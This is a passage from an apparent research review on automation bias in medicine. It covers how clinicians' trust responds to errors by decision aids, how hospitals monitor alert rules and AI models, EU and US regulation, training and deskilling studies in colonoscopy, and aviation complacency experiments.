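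Participants rated their trust before they saw the answer, so this drop was not a reaction to learning of the error. They seem to have found the recommendation implausible or the case difficult. Even so, 28 of the 68 accepted the recommendation.

Later errors did not steadily reduce trust either. Trust declined over the 21 cases in one series, ending at 3.21, but showed no overall decline in the other, where it ended at 4.32. Both groups had seen the aid give wrong advice 11 times. The cause of the difference is unclear because the series contained different cases and only one had a time limit. Still, the experiment shows that people can see an aid fail more often than it succeeds without losing trust in it.

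Other experiments cited by Choudhury and colleagues suggest that trust responds strongly to failures but does not closely match reliability. Yang and colleagues found that users adjusted their trust after each interaction with the automation, especially when it failed. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust sometimes fell even while a system was becoming more reliable, and that it was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor system. Evidence from months or years of clinical work is scarce, since the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed mostly measured short-term task performance.

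If doctors react mainly to errors they can see, their trust in an aid will depend on how obvious its errors are as well as how common. A doctor may stop trusting an AI scribe that turns the name of a stomach drug into "plant care", even though the mistake is harmless and she corrects it in seconds. She may keep trusting a scribe that leaves out one important symptom a week if she doesn't notice the omissions. And if a hospital repairs a fault that doctors have noticed, some of them may keep rejecting the aid's advice even though it is good again.

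## How hospitals monitor their aids, and what the rules require

A hospital that pools its doctors' experience can notice a failing aid sooner than any one doctor could. But the easiest signals to collect, such as how many alerts appear or how often doctors reject them, don't show whether the advice was right. Someone has to check the advice against the facts of the patients' cases.

### Counting alerts

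In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) tested how much alert counts alone can reveal. They reviewed five years of counts from 226 alert rules at Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital that used Epic's record system.

One of the researchers, Steven Kassakian, inspected a graph for each rule and picked out 21 rules with changes that didn't fit their purpose. A flu alert can normally disappear every summer, for example, but shouldn't be missing all winter. The team then questioned analysts, pharmacy staff and clinicians and searched old change notices to find out what had happened. Four rules had malfunctioned, eight had changed for legitimate reasons, and the team could not explain the other nine. One obstacle was that every edit to a rule overwrote the previous version.

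| Purpose of the alert | What went wrong | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Send doctors who order the blood thinner enoxaparin to a standard order form | The rule recognised only a placeholder for the drug, and routine maintenance added the real drug to doctors' search results | Fell from roughly 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 |
| Give a flu vaccine before discharge | Nobody switched the alert on for the season | Missing in two winters |
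| Record the height of blood-cancer patients, which affects their chemotherapy dose | The hospital discontinued the clinic's entry in the record system | Fell to zero |
| Prescribe an antiplatelet drug for coronary disease | Someone edited the list of drugs that stop the alert from appearing | At least doubled |

Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four faults before the study. The analyst who usually switched on the flu alert had been on leave both times. The edit to the coronary alert had lengthened the list of drugs that stop it from appearing, so the alert count should have fallen. Instead it rose, then later dropped to just below its old level, and nobody could explain either change.

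Inspecting hundreds of graphs takes a lot of an expert's time, so the researchers also tried statistical process control, a set of methods for telling a real change from ordinary variation. If an alert appears *c* times in an average month and nothing has changed, nearly all monthly counts should fall between

*c* − 3√*c* and *c* + 3√*c*.

An alert that fires an average of 80 times a month should stay between 53 and 107. If the hospital had been using a chart with such limits when the enoxaparin alert fell below ten, it could have caught the fault at the end of the first full month. The researchers also applied three tests for smaller but lasting changes, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average.

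The charts worked for only 154 of the rules, because the others had no stable period to use as a baseline. They flagged 18 of the 19 rules in this group that Kassakian had picked out as abnormal, along with 44 that had looked normal to him. The charts caught three of the four malfunctions but did not work for the flu alert.

The researchers report a sensitivity of 95% for the charts, but this figure measures agreement with Kassakian's judgement, not the share of real faults the charts caught. Nobody investigated the 44 extra rules the charts flagged. Some may have been broken, and others were probably false alarms. The test for eight counts in a row flagged 14 of the 18 rules, but a healthy rule also has about an 11% chance of producing such a run over 37 months, the average length of the records. By that estimate, chance would account for about 15 of the 44.

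Alert counts reveal a fault quickly when a common alert stops. They are slower for rare alerts. If an alert averages nine a month or fewer, the chart's lower limit is zero or less, so even a month with no alerts doesn't fall below it. A slow decline, like that of the amiodarone reminder in Boston, can also take a long time to notice. Counts can't reveal a fault that produces the usual number of alerts but for the wrong patients.

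Kassakian and colleagues estimate from their four confirmed malfunctions that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will probably find one or two malfunctions a year. The true rate could be higher, because some of the nine unexplained changes may also have been malfunctions.

### Changes in the data and in the scores

A risk score produces a result for every patient, so counting the results reveals little about whether the score is working. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest applying similar charts to the data that go into a model, such as patients' average blood pressure or the share of missing test results. A hospital can do this without waiting for outcomes. If its laboratory starts reporting a common test in different units, the average result for that test may jump within a day.

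A change in the data doesn't show that the model has become less accurate, though. If the hospital begins to admit younger patients, the model may predict their risks just as well. A model can also become less accurate while its data look normal. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating the condition, the drugs a patient has taken may no longer predict blood pressure in the same way.

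Charting many kinds of data separately also produces false alarms. If each of 200 charts has a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, staff would have about two false alarms to investigate every month.

Hospitals can also watch the scores themselves, for example by tracking the share of patients a model rates as high risk. This would have revealed the surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 without relying on complaints from nurses. But this method can miss a change in patients' true risk. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate the risk at one where 20% do. If sepsis became twice as common at a single hospital and the scores stayed the same, a chart of the scores would show nothing unusual. The review also cites a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years.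 The models kept ranking patients well, but their predicted risks drifted from the actual rates.

A hospital can monitor a language model by asking it the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers. In one study that Guan and colleagues describe, researchers repeated questions from a radiology exam after several months, and GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of the new answers may have been better, and a language model can also give different answers on the same day. The hospital would therefore need to ask each question several times and have someone mark the answers.

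Because all of these methods detect change, they can miss an aid that was poor from the start. A chart of QRISK2's faulty scores, for example, could have stayed steady for years.

### What clinicians report and reject

Users can complain quickly when alerts become a nuisance, as Michigan's nurses did about the sepsis model. But extra alerts don't always bring complaints. Oregon's coronary alert went from about 200 a month to at least 400, which is only about seven more a day, so many doctors may have seen too few to notice. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, a study of 68 faults from 14 US sites, used interviews and surveys to find them and also analysed alert counts and overrides.

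The override rate reflects every user's decisions about an aid's advice, without anyone having to write a report. It should rise if the advice gets worse, but clinicians who rely on the aid too much won't reject most of the bad advice.

Suppose 10% of an aid's recommendations are wrong and doctors reject a third of those. Overrides of wrong advice then make up 3.3% of all cases. If wrong advice doubles to 20% and doctors still reject a third of it, these overrides rise only to 6.7%. The hospital can't see even this increase directly, because the software records that a doctor rejected the advice but not whether the advice was wrong. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, *r* the share of wrong advice that doctors reject and *s* the share of correct advice they reject, then

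override rate = *w* · *r* + (1 − *w*) · *s*.

The table assumes that doctors at first reject 10% of correct advice.

| | Wrong advice | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Override rate | Cases in which doctors follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 10% | 33% | 10% | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| After it, with the same habits | 20% | 33% | 10% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| After it, with less checking | 20% | 25% | 9% | 12.2% | 15.0% |

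In the second row, doctors follow wrong advice twice as often as before, but the override rate rises by only 2.4 percentage points. A new group of junior doctors or a busy winter could easily cause a change of that size. In the third row, doctors also trust the aid a little more, and the override rate is slightly lower than before the decline. A manager who watched only the override rate might think the aid had improved.

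If doctors' habits stay the same, each extra percentage point of wrong advice changes the override rate by only *r* − *s* percentage points, where *r* is the share of wrong advice they reject and *s* is the share of correct advice they reject. At the rejection rates in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues (half of wrong advice and about 16% of correct advice), ten more points of wrong advice would raise the override rate by about 3.4 points. Stronger automation bias weakens this signal because doctors reject less of the wrong advice. If they reject wrong and correct advice equally often, the override rate won't change at all.

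Overrides are still worth recording, especially when doctors give a reason. A sudden jump in overrides or doctors' comments can expose an obvious fault, as with the cyclosporine alert. But a low override rate can mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

### Checking a random sample

A hospital can choose cases at random, whether or not the doctor followed the aid's advice, and have a reviewer work out what was true of each patient without seeing that advice. The doctors' trust in the aid then doesn't affect which errors the hospital finds. The sample can also show that an aid has been unreliable from its first day.

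Suppose the hospital reviews 100 cases a month and the aid is normally wrong in 10% of them. If the error rate stays at 10%, the sample will contain 16 or more errors in only about 4% of months. If it doubles to 20%, there is an 87% chance of at least 16 errors in the first month's sample. A smaller decline takes more cases to detect, as in the earlier calculation of how long a single doctor would need.

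The main drawback is the time reviews take. Assuming 15 minutes per review, 100 reviews a month take 25 hours. Doing this for ten aids would take 250 hours a month, more than one full-time reviewer could work. Reviewers can also disagree, as the physicians who judged AI Consult's effects at Penda did. Feng and colleagues add that some outcomes, such as a later cancer, become known only after a long delay. In those cases, even a perfectly random sample can't give an early warning.

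Random samples are also a poor way to find rare errors. If a mammography AI misses one or two cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 100 mammograms will usually include none of the missed cancers. If reviewers find no errors in 59 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the hospital would need 299 cases without an error.

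A hospital can find missed cases faster by checking patients who later turned out to have the disease. For example, it could take everyone treated for sepsis in intensive care and count how many the model flagged in time. This sample is no longer random, and it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. Similarly, a hospital that checks its alert rules by reviewing only the alerts that appeared will not find cases where an alert should have appeared but didn't.

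Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for falls in accuracy, using methods that need few verified cases. Hospitals could reasonably run the automatic counts every day, since these take little effort, and check regular random samples to see whether the advice is still right.

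### How many hospitals check

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report checking it to some extent. In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58% had done so for all or most of their models. Another 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated or monitored any models after introducing them, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health software.

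These figures probably make monitoring look more thorough than it is. A hospital could answer yes whether it checked a model once after installing it or checks it every month. About half of the hospitals didn't respond, and the researchers could correct only for known differences such as size and ownership. The questions were also limited to predictive models, so the answers don't show how many hospitals monitor their alert rules or AI scribes.

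An analysis of the previous year's survey gives lower figures. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. Hospitals that buy models because they lack those skills are therefore less likely to find out that a model doesn't suit their patients.

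In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, but each may also assume that another is watching. Only 41% of hospitals named IT staff, who are often the people able to collect the daily counts.

### European duties that have not yet begun

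Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

Under the Act, a maker must keep collecting evidence of how its product performs after sale. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the product according to the maker's instructions. If the product appears dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and tell the maker.

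None of these duties applies yet to AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new start date for these devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The date for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

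The rules may change again before then. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the European Commission has proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for such products. Those rules already require makers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents.

The AI Act's duty to promote AI literacy among staff already applies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the revised duty an "obligation of means", so organisations must make an effort but don't have to guarantee a result.

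Article 14 sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice. Qazi's first trial with trained doctors suggests that awareness alone may not protect them. The duty to monitor may be more useful, but only if the maker's instructions require more than a count of complaints and overrides.

### American rules and the tools outside them

In the United States, a maker's duties depend mainly on whether its software counts as a medical device. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, Congress exempted decision aids in 2016 if they meet four conditions. The aid must not analyse medical images, so an AI that reads mammograms is a device. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A simple reminder to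 order a thyroid test would usually qualify.

The last condition rests on the idea that an explanation protects against over-reliance, but the experiments with heatmaps and citations give only limited support for this. The condition requires only that doctors be able to check the advice, whether or not they do.

The Food and Drug Administration explained its current reading of the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Legal commentators describe its treatment of automation bias differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed automation bias and urgent decisions from its discussion of whether software merely supports a professional. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says that software for time-critical decisions is still a device and that the agency still warns about automation bias. Both accounts can be right if the agency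 dropped these factors from one condition but kept them in another, such as independent review. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* points out that the guidance is not binding.

Once a device is on the market, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. These reports depend on someone connecting the harm with the software, which seldom happens when an aid has silently missed a problem. Makers often have no plan to look for such failures themselves. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the agency had a plan for monitoring after release.

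Accreditation bodies could ask hospitals for more. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after introducing them, train their staff and share reports of safety problems confidentially. It was voluntary when it was published, so a hospital could ignore it without losing its accreditation.

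Some of the aids in earlier sections fall largely outside both the American device rules and the AI Act's high-risk duties. An alert rule that a hospital writes for its own doctors will often be exempt in the United States, and a simple rule may not count as AI under the European Act. AI scribes are harder to classify because their makers generally present them as tools for documentation, not diagnosis, but their drafts can include diagnoses. A doctor may also use a general chatbot whose maker never intended it for medical decisions. If she uses it on her own phone, the hospital may not know there is an aid to monitor.

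## Training clinicians, and whether their skill lasts

A hospital can't monitor a chatbot that a doctor uses on her own phone, so her patients depend on her ability to spot bad advice. Training might improve that ability, and it can mean a course on AI in general, an instructor's warning that an aid makes mistakes, or practice with an aid that fails while doctors are using it.

The evidence on general courses is thin. Qazi's first trial can't show whether its 20-hour course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

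### Practising with an aid that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated technical system while doing other tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested what the fault was. During training, some participants experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only warned that the aid might fail.

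Participants who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully than the others did, or make fewer commission errors. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, these participants seem to have learned to distrust only the part of the aid that had failed.

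If clinicians learn the same way, a radiologist who practises on cancers the AI left unmarked may search unmarked tissue more carefully but still accept a false mark. Her training would have to include both missed cancers and false marks.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This does not rule out a benefit from training, which can reduce errors without eliminating them.

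The closest test with clinicians is the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, in which participants still accepted many wrong recommendations despite feedback after every case. The researchers did not intend it as training, though. The traffic-light trial tested a warning beside each piece of advice rather than training. A proper test would give one group of clinicians practice with an aid's errors and another group only a warning, then compare how both handle new errors.

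Practice with a failing aid could also make doctors too suspicious. Under the earlier formula for Chanda's doctors, an aid that is right 90% of the time adds 14.4 correct answers per 100 cases. Suppose training raises the doctors' resistance to wrong advice from 65% to 80% but lowers their uptake of correct advice from 64% to 50% (invented figures). The same aid would then add only 11.7 correct answers. If the aid were right just 60% of the time, the training would increase its benefit from 1.2 to 3.1. Instructors who show doctors ten errors in an hour should therefore also tell them how rare such errors are in ordinary use.

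### Wrong advice about autism

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that the effect of wrong advice depended on whether clinicians had completed their medical training. None of the 21 participants had any formal education in AI.

Each participant read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software called ADIS underlined behaviour that matched the official criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers chose eight children in all, and the suggestion was wrong for two of them. The table shows how many decisions were correct.

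| | Completed medical training | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 15 of 22 | 13 of 20 |
| ADIS was right | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| ADIS was wrong | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The trainees made the wrong decision every time ADIS was wrong, but this result comes from only ten decisions about two children. Four of those decisions were correct, and if the four had been spread at random among the ten, the trainees would have made none of them about 7% of the time. The researchers' test, which also included the cases in which ADIS was right, gave a significant result (p = 0.031), but it treated two decisions by the same person as independent.

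Another problem with one of the two records was that the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child, whom they called River, had autism. ADIS suggested that River did not, and only two of the six participants who saw its suggestion decided correctly. Among the six who judged River without ADIS, three of the four trainees were right and both fully trained clinicians were wrong. With so few decisions, the apparent advantage of experience can reverse between rows of a table.

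Participants were about as confident when ADIS was wrong as when it was right. This matters particularly for trainees, because a trainee who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask a senior colleague. Leroy and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians about AI, but did not test whether this would help.

### Testing an explanation or believing it

Teng and colleagues' trial of 111 medical students is stronger evidence that beginners are vulnerable, because it had a group without AI. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about written cases. Those who received misleading AI explanations were less accurate than those who had no AI. Correct, expert-checked explanations did not improve accuracy. The students' confidence rose with AI help, and those with misleading explanations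 tended to be confident whether or not they were right.

It is harder to see why correct explanations did not help than why misleading ones did harm. Students may learn less from a fluent, ready-made answer than from working through a problem. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest gain, since each group had only 37 students if the groups were equal.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more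 than experienced doctors did.

Orson Xu, who led the study, explains that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. Suppose an AI calls a mole harmless because its border is smooth and its colour even. An experienced doctor knows that some melanomas look like this too, so she also asks about things the explanation left out, such as how fast the mole has grown. A student sees that the border is smooth and feels that he has confirmed the diagnosis, when he has confirmed only the AI's description of the mole.

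An invented example shows how much more the expert learns from the same explanation. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. The experienced doctor finds its explanations convincing in 90% of the cases it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. When an explanation convinces her, the chance that the AI is right rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%.

When the explanation doesn't convince her, the chance that the AI is right falls to 36%, and she has good reason to overrule it. The student finds the explanation convincing in 95% of cases where the AI is right and 90% of cases where it is wrong. For him, a convincing explanation raises the chance that the AI is right only from 80% to 81%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 67%. Following the AI may still be his best choice, but a convincing explanation shouldn't make him more confident in it.

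Experience did not fully protect physicians from automation bias. They deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation. Seeing the suggestion first made little difference to Pesapane's radiologists, so the benefit of answering first may depend on the task or on how the AI presents its advice.

Supervision might help students learn to question an AI. The editorial that describes Teng's trial also discusses a study by Xin and colleagues, who followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital training. The students used AI to read images and support diagnoses while senior clinicians supervised them. Students who used AI more went on to report knowing more about it, and those who reported knowing more went on to rate their critical thinking higher. Because the students rated themselves,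 the study can't show whether they became better at catching an AI's mistakes.

### Four Polish centres before and after AI

A doctor can check an AI's advice only if she can still judge the case herself, and regular help from the AI might weaken that ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

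The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
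|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The decline may have mainly involved less dangerous growths, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. The doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight in the later colonoscopies without it.

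The last row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. If the centres had begun to see patients with fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, and it did, although the decline with AI could be due to chance. But the same pattern could also arise if doctors had become less careful and the AI made up for part of the loss.

The patients and the workload changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had time to examine more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long they took. The later patients without AI included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, and were slightly younger, which should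 have lowered it. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of all patients without AI, so adjustment could not remove every difference.

One centre had an unusually large influence on the result. Its doctors had found adenomas in 39.7% of patients before AI, far more than doctors elsewhere, and their rate then fell by 12.1 percentage points. An exceptionally high rate is often partly due to luck and tends to fall later, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Without this centre, the published counts show a drop from 24.7% to 20.2%, small enough to be due to chance.

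Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so a change in attention seems more likely. Doctors used to the AI's marks may have searched less actively when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which eye movements decreased during colonoscopy with AI. A reminder might be enough to correct a lapse in attention, whereas regaining a lost skill would take practice.

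### Results from Norway, Japan and the United States

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied the same question in Norway and found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

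The six experienced doctors found a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then found a polyp in 36.3% of patients without it. But the patients had changed, and after adjustment these doctors' detection rate was no better than before they used AI. The AI had helped them while it was on but had not made them better or worse on their own.

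This weakens the case that AI causes a loss of skill but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to those. The Norwegian doctors lost the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Switching may make it easier to relax on the days without AI, although neither study tested this.

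In Japan, doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, because their hospital had installed it in only half of its endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years and 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups examined with and without AI were similar. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the software arrived became better at finding them unaided, while the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one centre and that the team included developers of the software.

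Henry and East raise a different concern about the Japanese data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). Doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, 31 compared with 16. Henry and East suggest that the AI may have drawn attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. This is plausible, but imperfect matching also makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

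Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them could have performed below their usual standard when working without it. A US study, reported in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), avoids this problem by using the period before AI as its baseline. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration facilities. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the AI became available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it did not. Any loss of unaided skill was therefore too small to cancel the benefit while the AI was available.

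The study could not show how well these doctors would do if the AI failed. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could rely too heavily on AI, which would hide gaps in their skill until they had to work without it.

### How lost skill could hide a failing aid

If a doctor's own skill declines, more frequent disagreements with an aid become a weaker warning that it has got worse. When she is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases and the aid in a share *q*, and their errors are independent, they disagree in a share

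*a*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *a*)

of cases. If the aid's accuracy falls by some number of points, disagreements rise by that number times (2*a* − 1). A doctor who is right 85% of the time will see 70% of the aid's decline as extra disagreements. One who is right 75% of the time will see half of it, and one who does no better than a coin toss will see none.

In the example at the start, disagreements rose from 18.5% to 29% of cases when the aid's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. If the doctor's accuracy had already slipped from 85% to 75%, disagreements would rise from 27.5% to 35%. With the cumulative-sum test described earlier and a threshold of 5, she would need about 124 cases to detect the aid's decline at her original accuracy and about 298 at her lower accuracy. Her loss of skill would more than double the delay in detecting the decline, even if she recorded every disagreement.

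A hospital that counts disagreements could also misread them. If the doctor's accuracy fell from 85% to 75% while the aid stayed at 95%, disagreements would rise from 18.5% to 27.5%, almost as much as if the aid had failed. The hospital might then replace a good aid because its doctors had become less accurate. To find out which had changed, it would have to check a sample of cases against the patients' actual conditions.

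None of these studies directly measured whether doctors who lose skill take longer to notice that an AI has become unreliable. The colonoscopy studies tested how well doctors worked without AI, but not how soon they noticed such a change. To measure both, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without an AI aid for several months, then test their unaided skill. All the doctors would then read stored images with an aid that gets worse without warning, and the researchers would count how many cases each doctor read before reporting a problem.

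Meanwhile, hospitals could test their doctors' unaided performance from time to time, which Sánchez thinks is worth evaluating. Such checks would have to pool many doctors' results. By the same cumulative-sum calculation, detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 430 colonoscopies performed without AI. At the pace recorded in the Polish study before AI was introduced, a centre would need six or seven months to collect that many, and a single doctor would need about two and a half years.

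## What aviation found, and how much of it holds in medicine

Much of what researchers believe about automation bias in doctors comes from experiments on flying. Many participants were volunteers at a desktop computer, and in some experiments they could check the automation against instruments that were always right. Doctors seldom have such instruments, so each finding needs a separate comparison with the medical evidence.

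### Supervising automation that never varies

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments in which complacency measurably made people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator. In the main task, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while supervising software that detected and corrected faults on a set of gauges. They had to catch any fault the software missed.

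The first experiment had 24 participants, with 16 faults occurring every ten minutes, according to an early account by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The software always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. All the participants knew that it could fail.

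Participants with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with constant software caught far fewer, and the gap was clear after about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but did not catch up.

Participants whose software always caught nine faults did about as badly as those whose software always caught 14. The constancy of the software's performance mattered, rather than its level of reliability, although people often take this work to mean that reliable automation makes its users careless. But the experiment had only about six people at each constant level, so it could have missed a modest effect of reliability.

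Complacency can cancel out an improvement in automation. Suppose an attentive person catches 80% of the faults the software misses, and a complacent person catches 30%. If the software finds nine of every 16 faults and its supervisor is attentive, about 9% of faults go uncaught. If the software finds 14 of every 16 but its supervisor is complacent, the share is the same. A hospital could therefore replace a mediocre aid with a much better one and catch no more faults if its staff became complacent.

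None of the medical studies described earlier compared an aid of constant reliability with one whose reliability varied. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's study resemble a period of constant reliability, but every radiologist saw them, so there was no group without them for comparison.

The 1993 paper also reports that people detected failures very efficiently when they only had to watch the gauges, regardless of how the software behaved. Complacency should therefore be worst where clinicians do several things at once, as in an emergency department. In most of the reading experiments, specialists had nothing else to do, so the results may understate how often a busy doctor skips a check.

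### Wrong instructions beside accurate gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment that she, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone.

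Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
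| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of 6.0 follows from the totals. Students without the aid received no wrong instructions, so they could not follow any.

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or map. Students with the aid still did better overall. At these rates, the aid would have to fail in about 20% of events, half omissions and half wrong instructions, before students were better off without it. The break-even point was the same for pathologists on the easier liver cancer cases.

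Every event counts equally in the total, though, and pressing eleven buttons on time would not make up for missing one engine fire. Part of the benefit also came from the scoring. Any response counted on the unannounced events, but on the 88 others a student had to press the right button, which the aid named.

Distrusting the aid did not protect the students from automation bias. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Choudhury's participants also kept accepting wrong recommendations after seeing many errors. A hospital that asks its doctors how much they trust an aid may therefore learn little about whether they check it.

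### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

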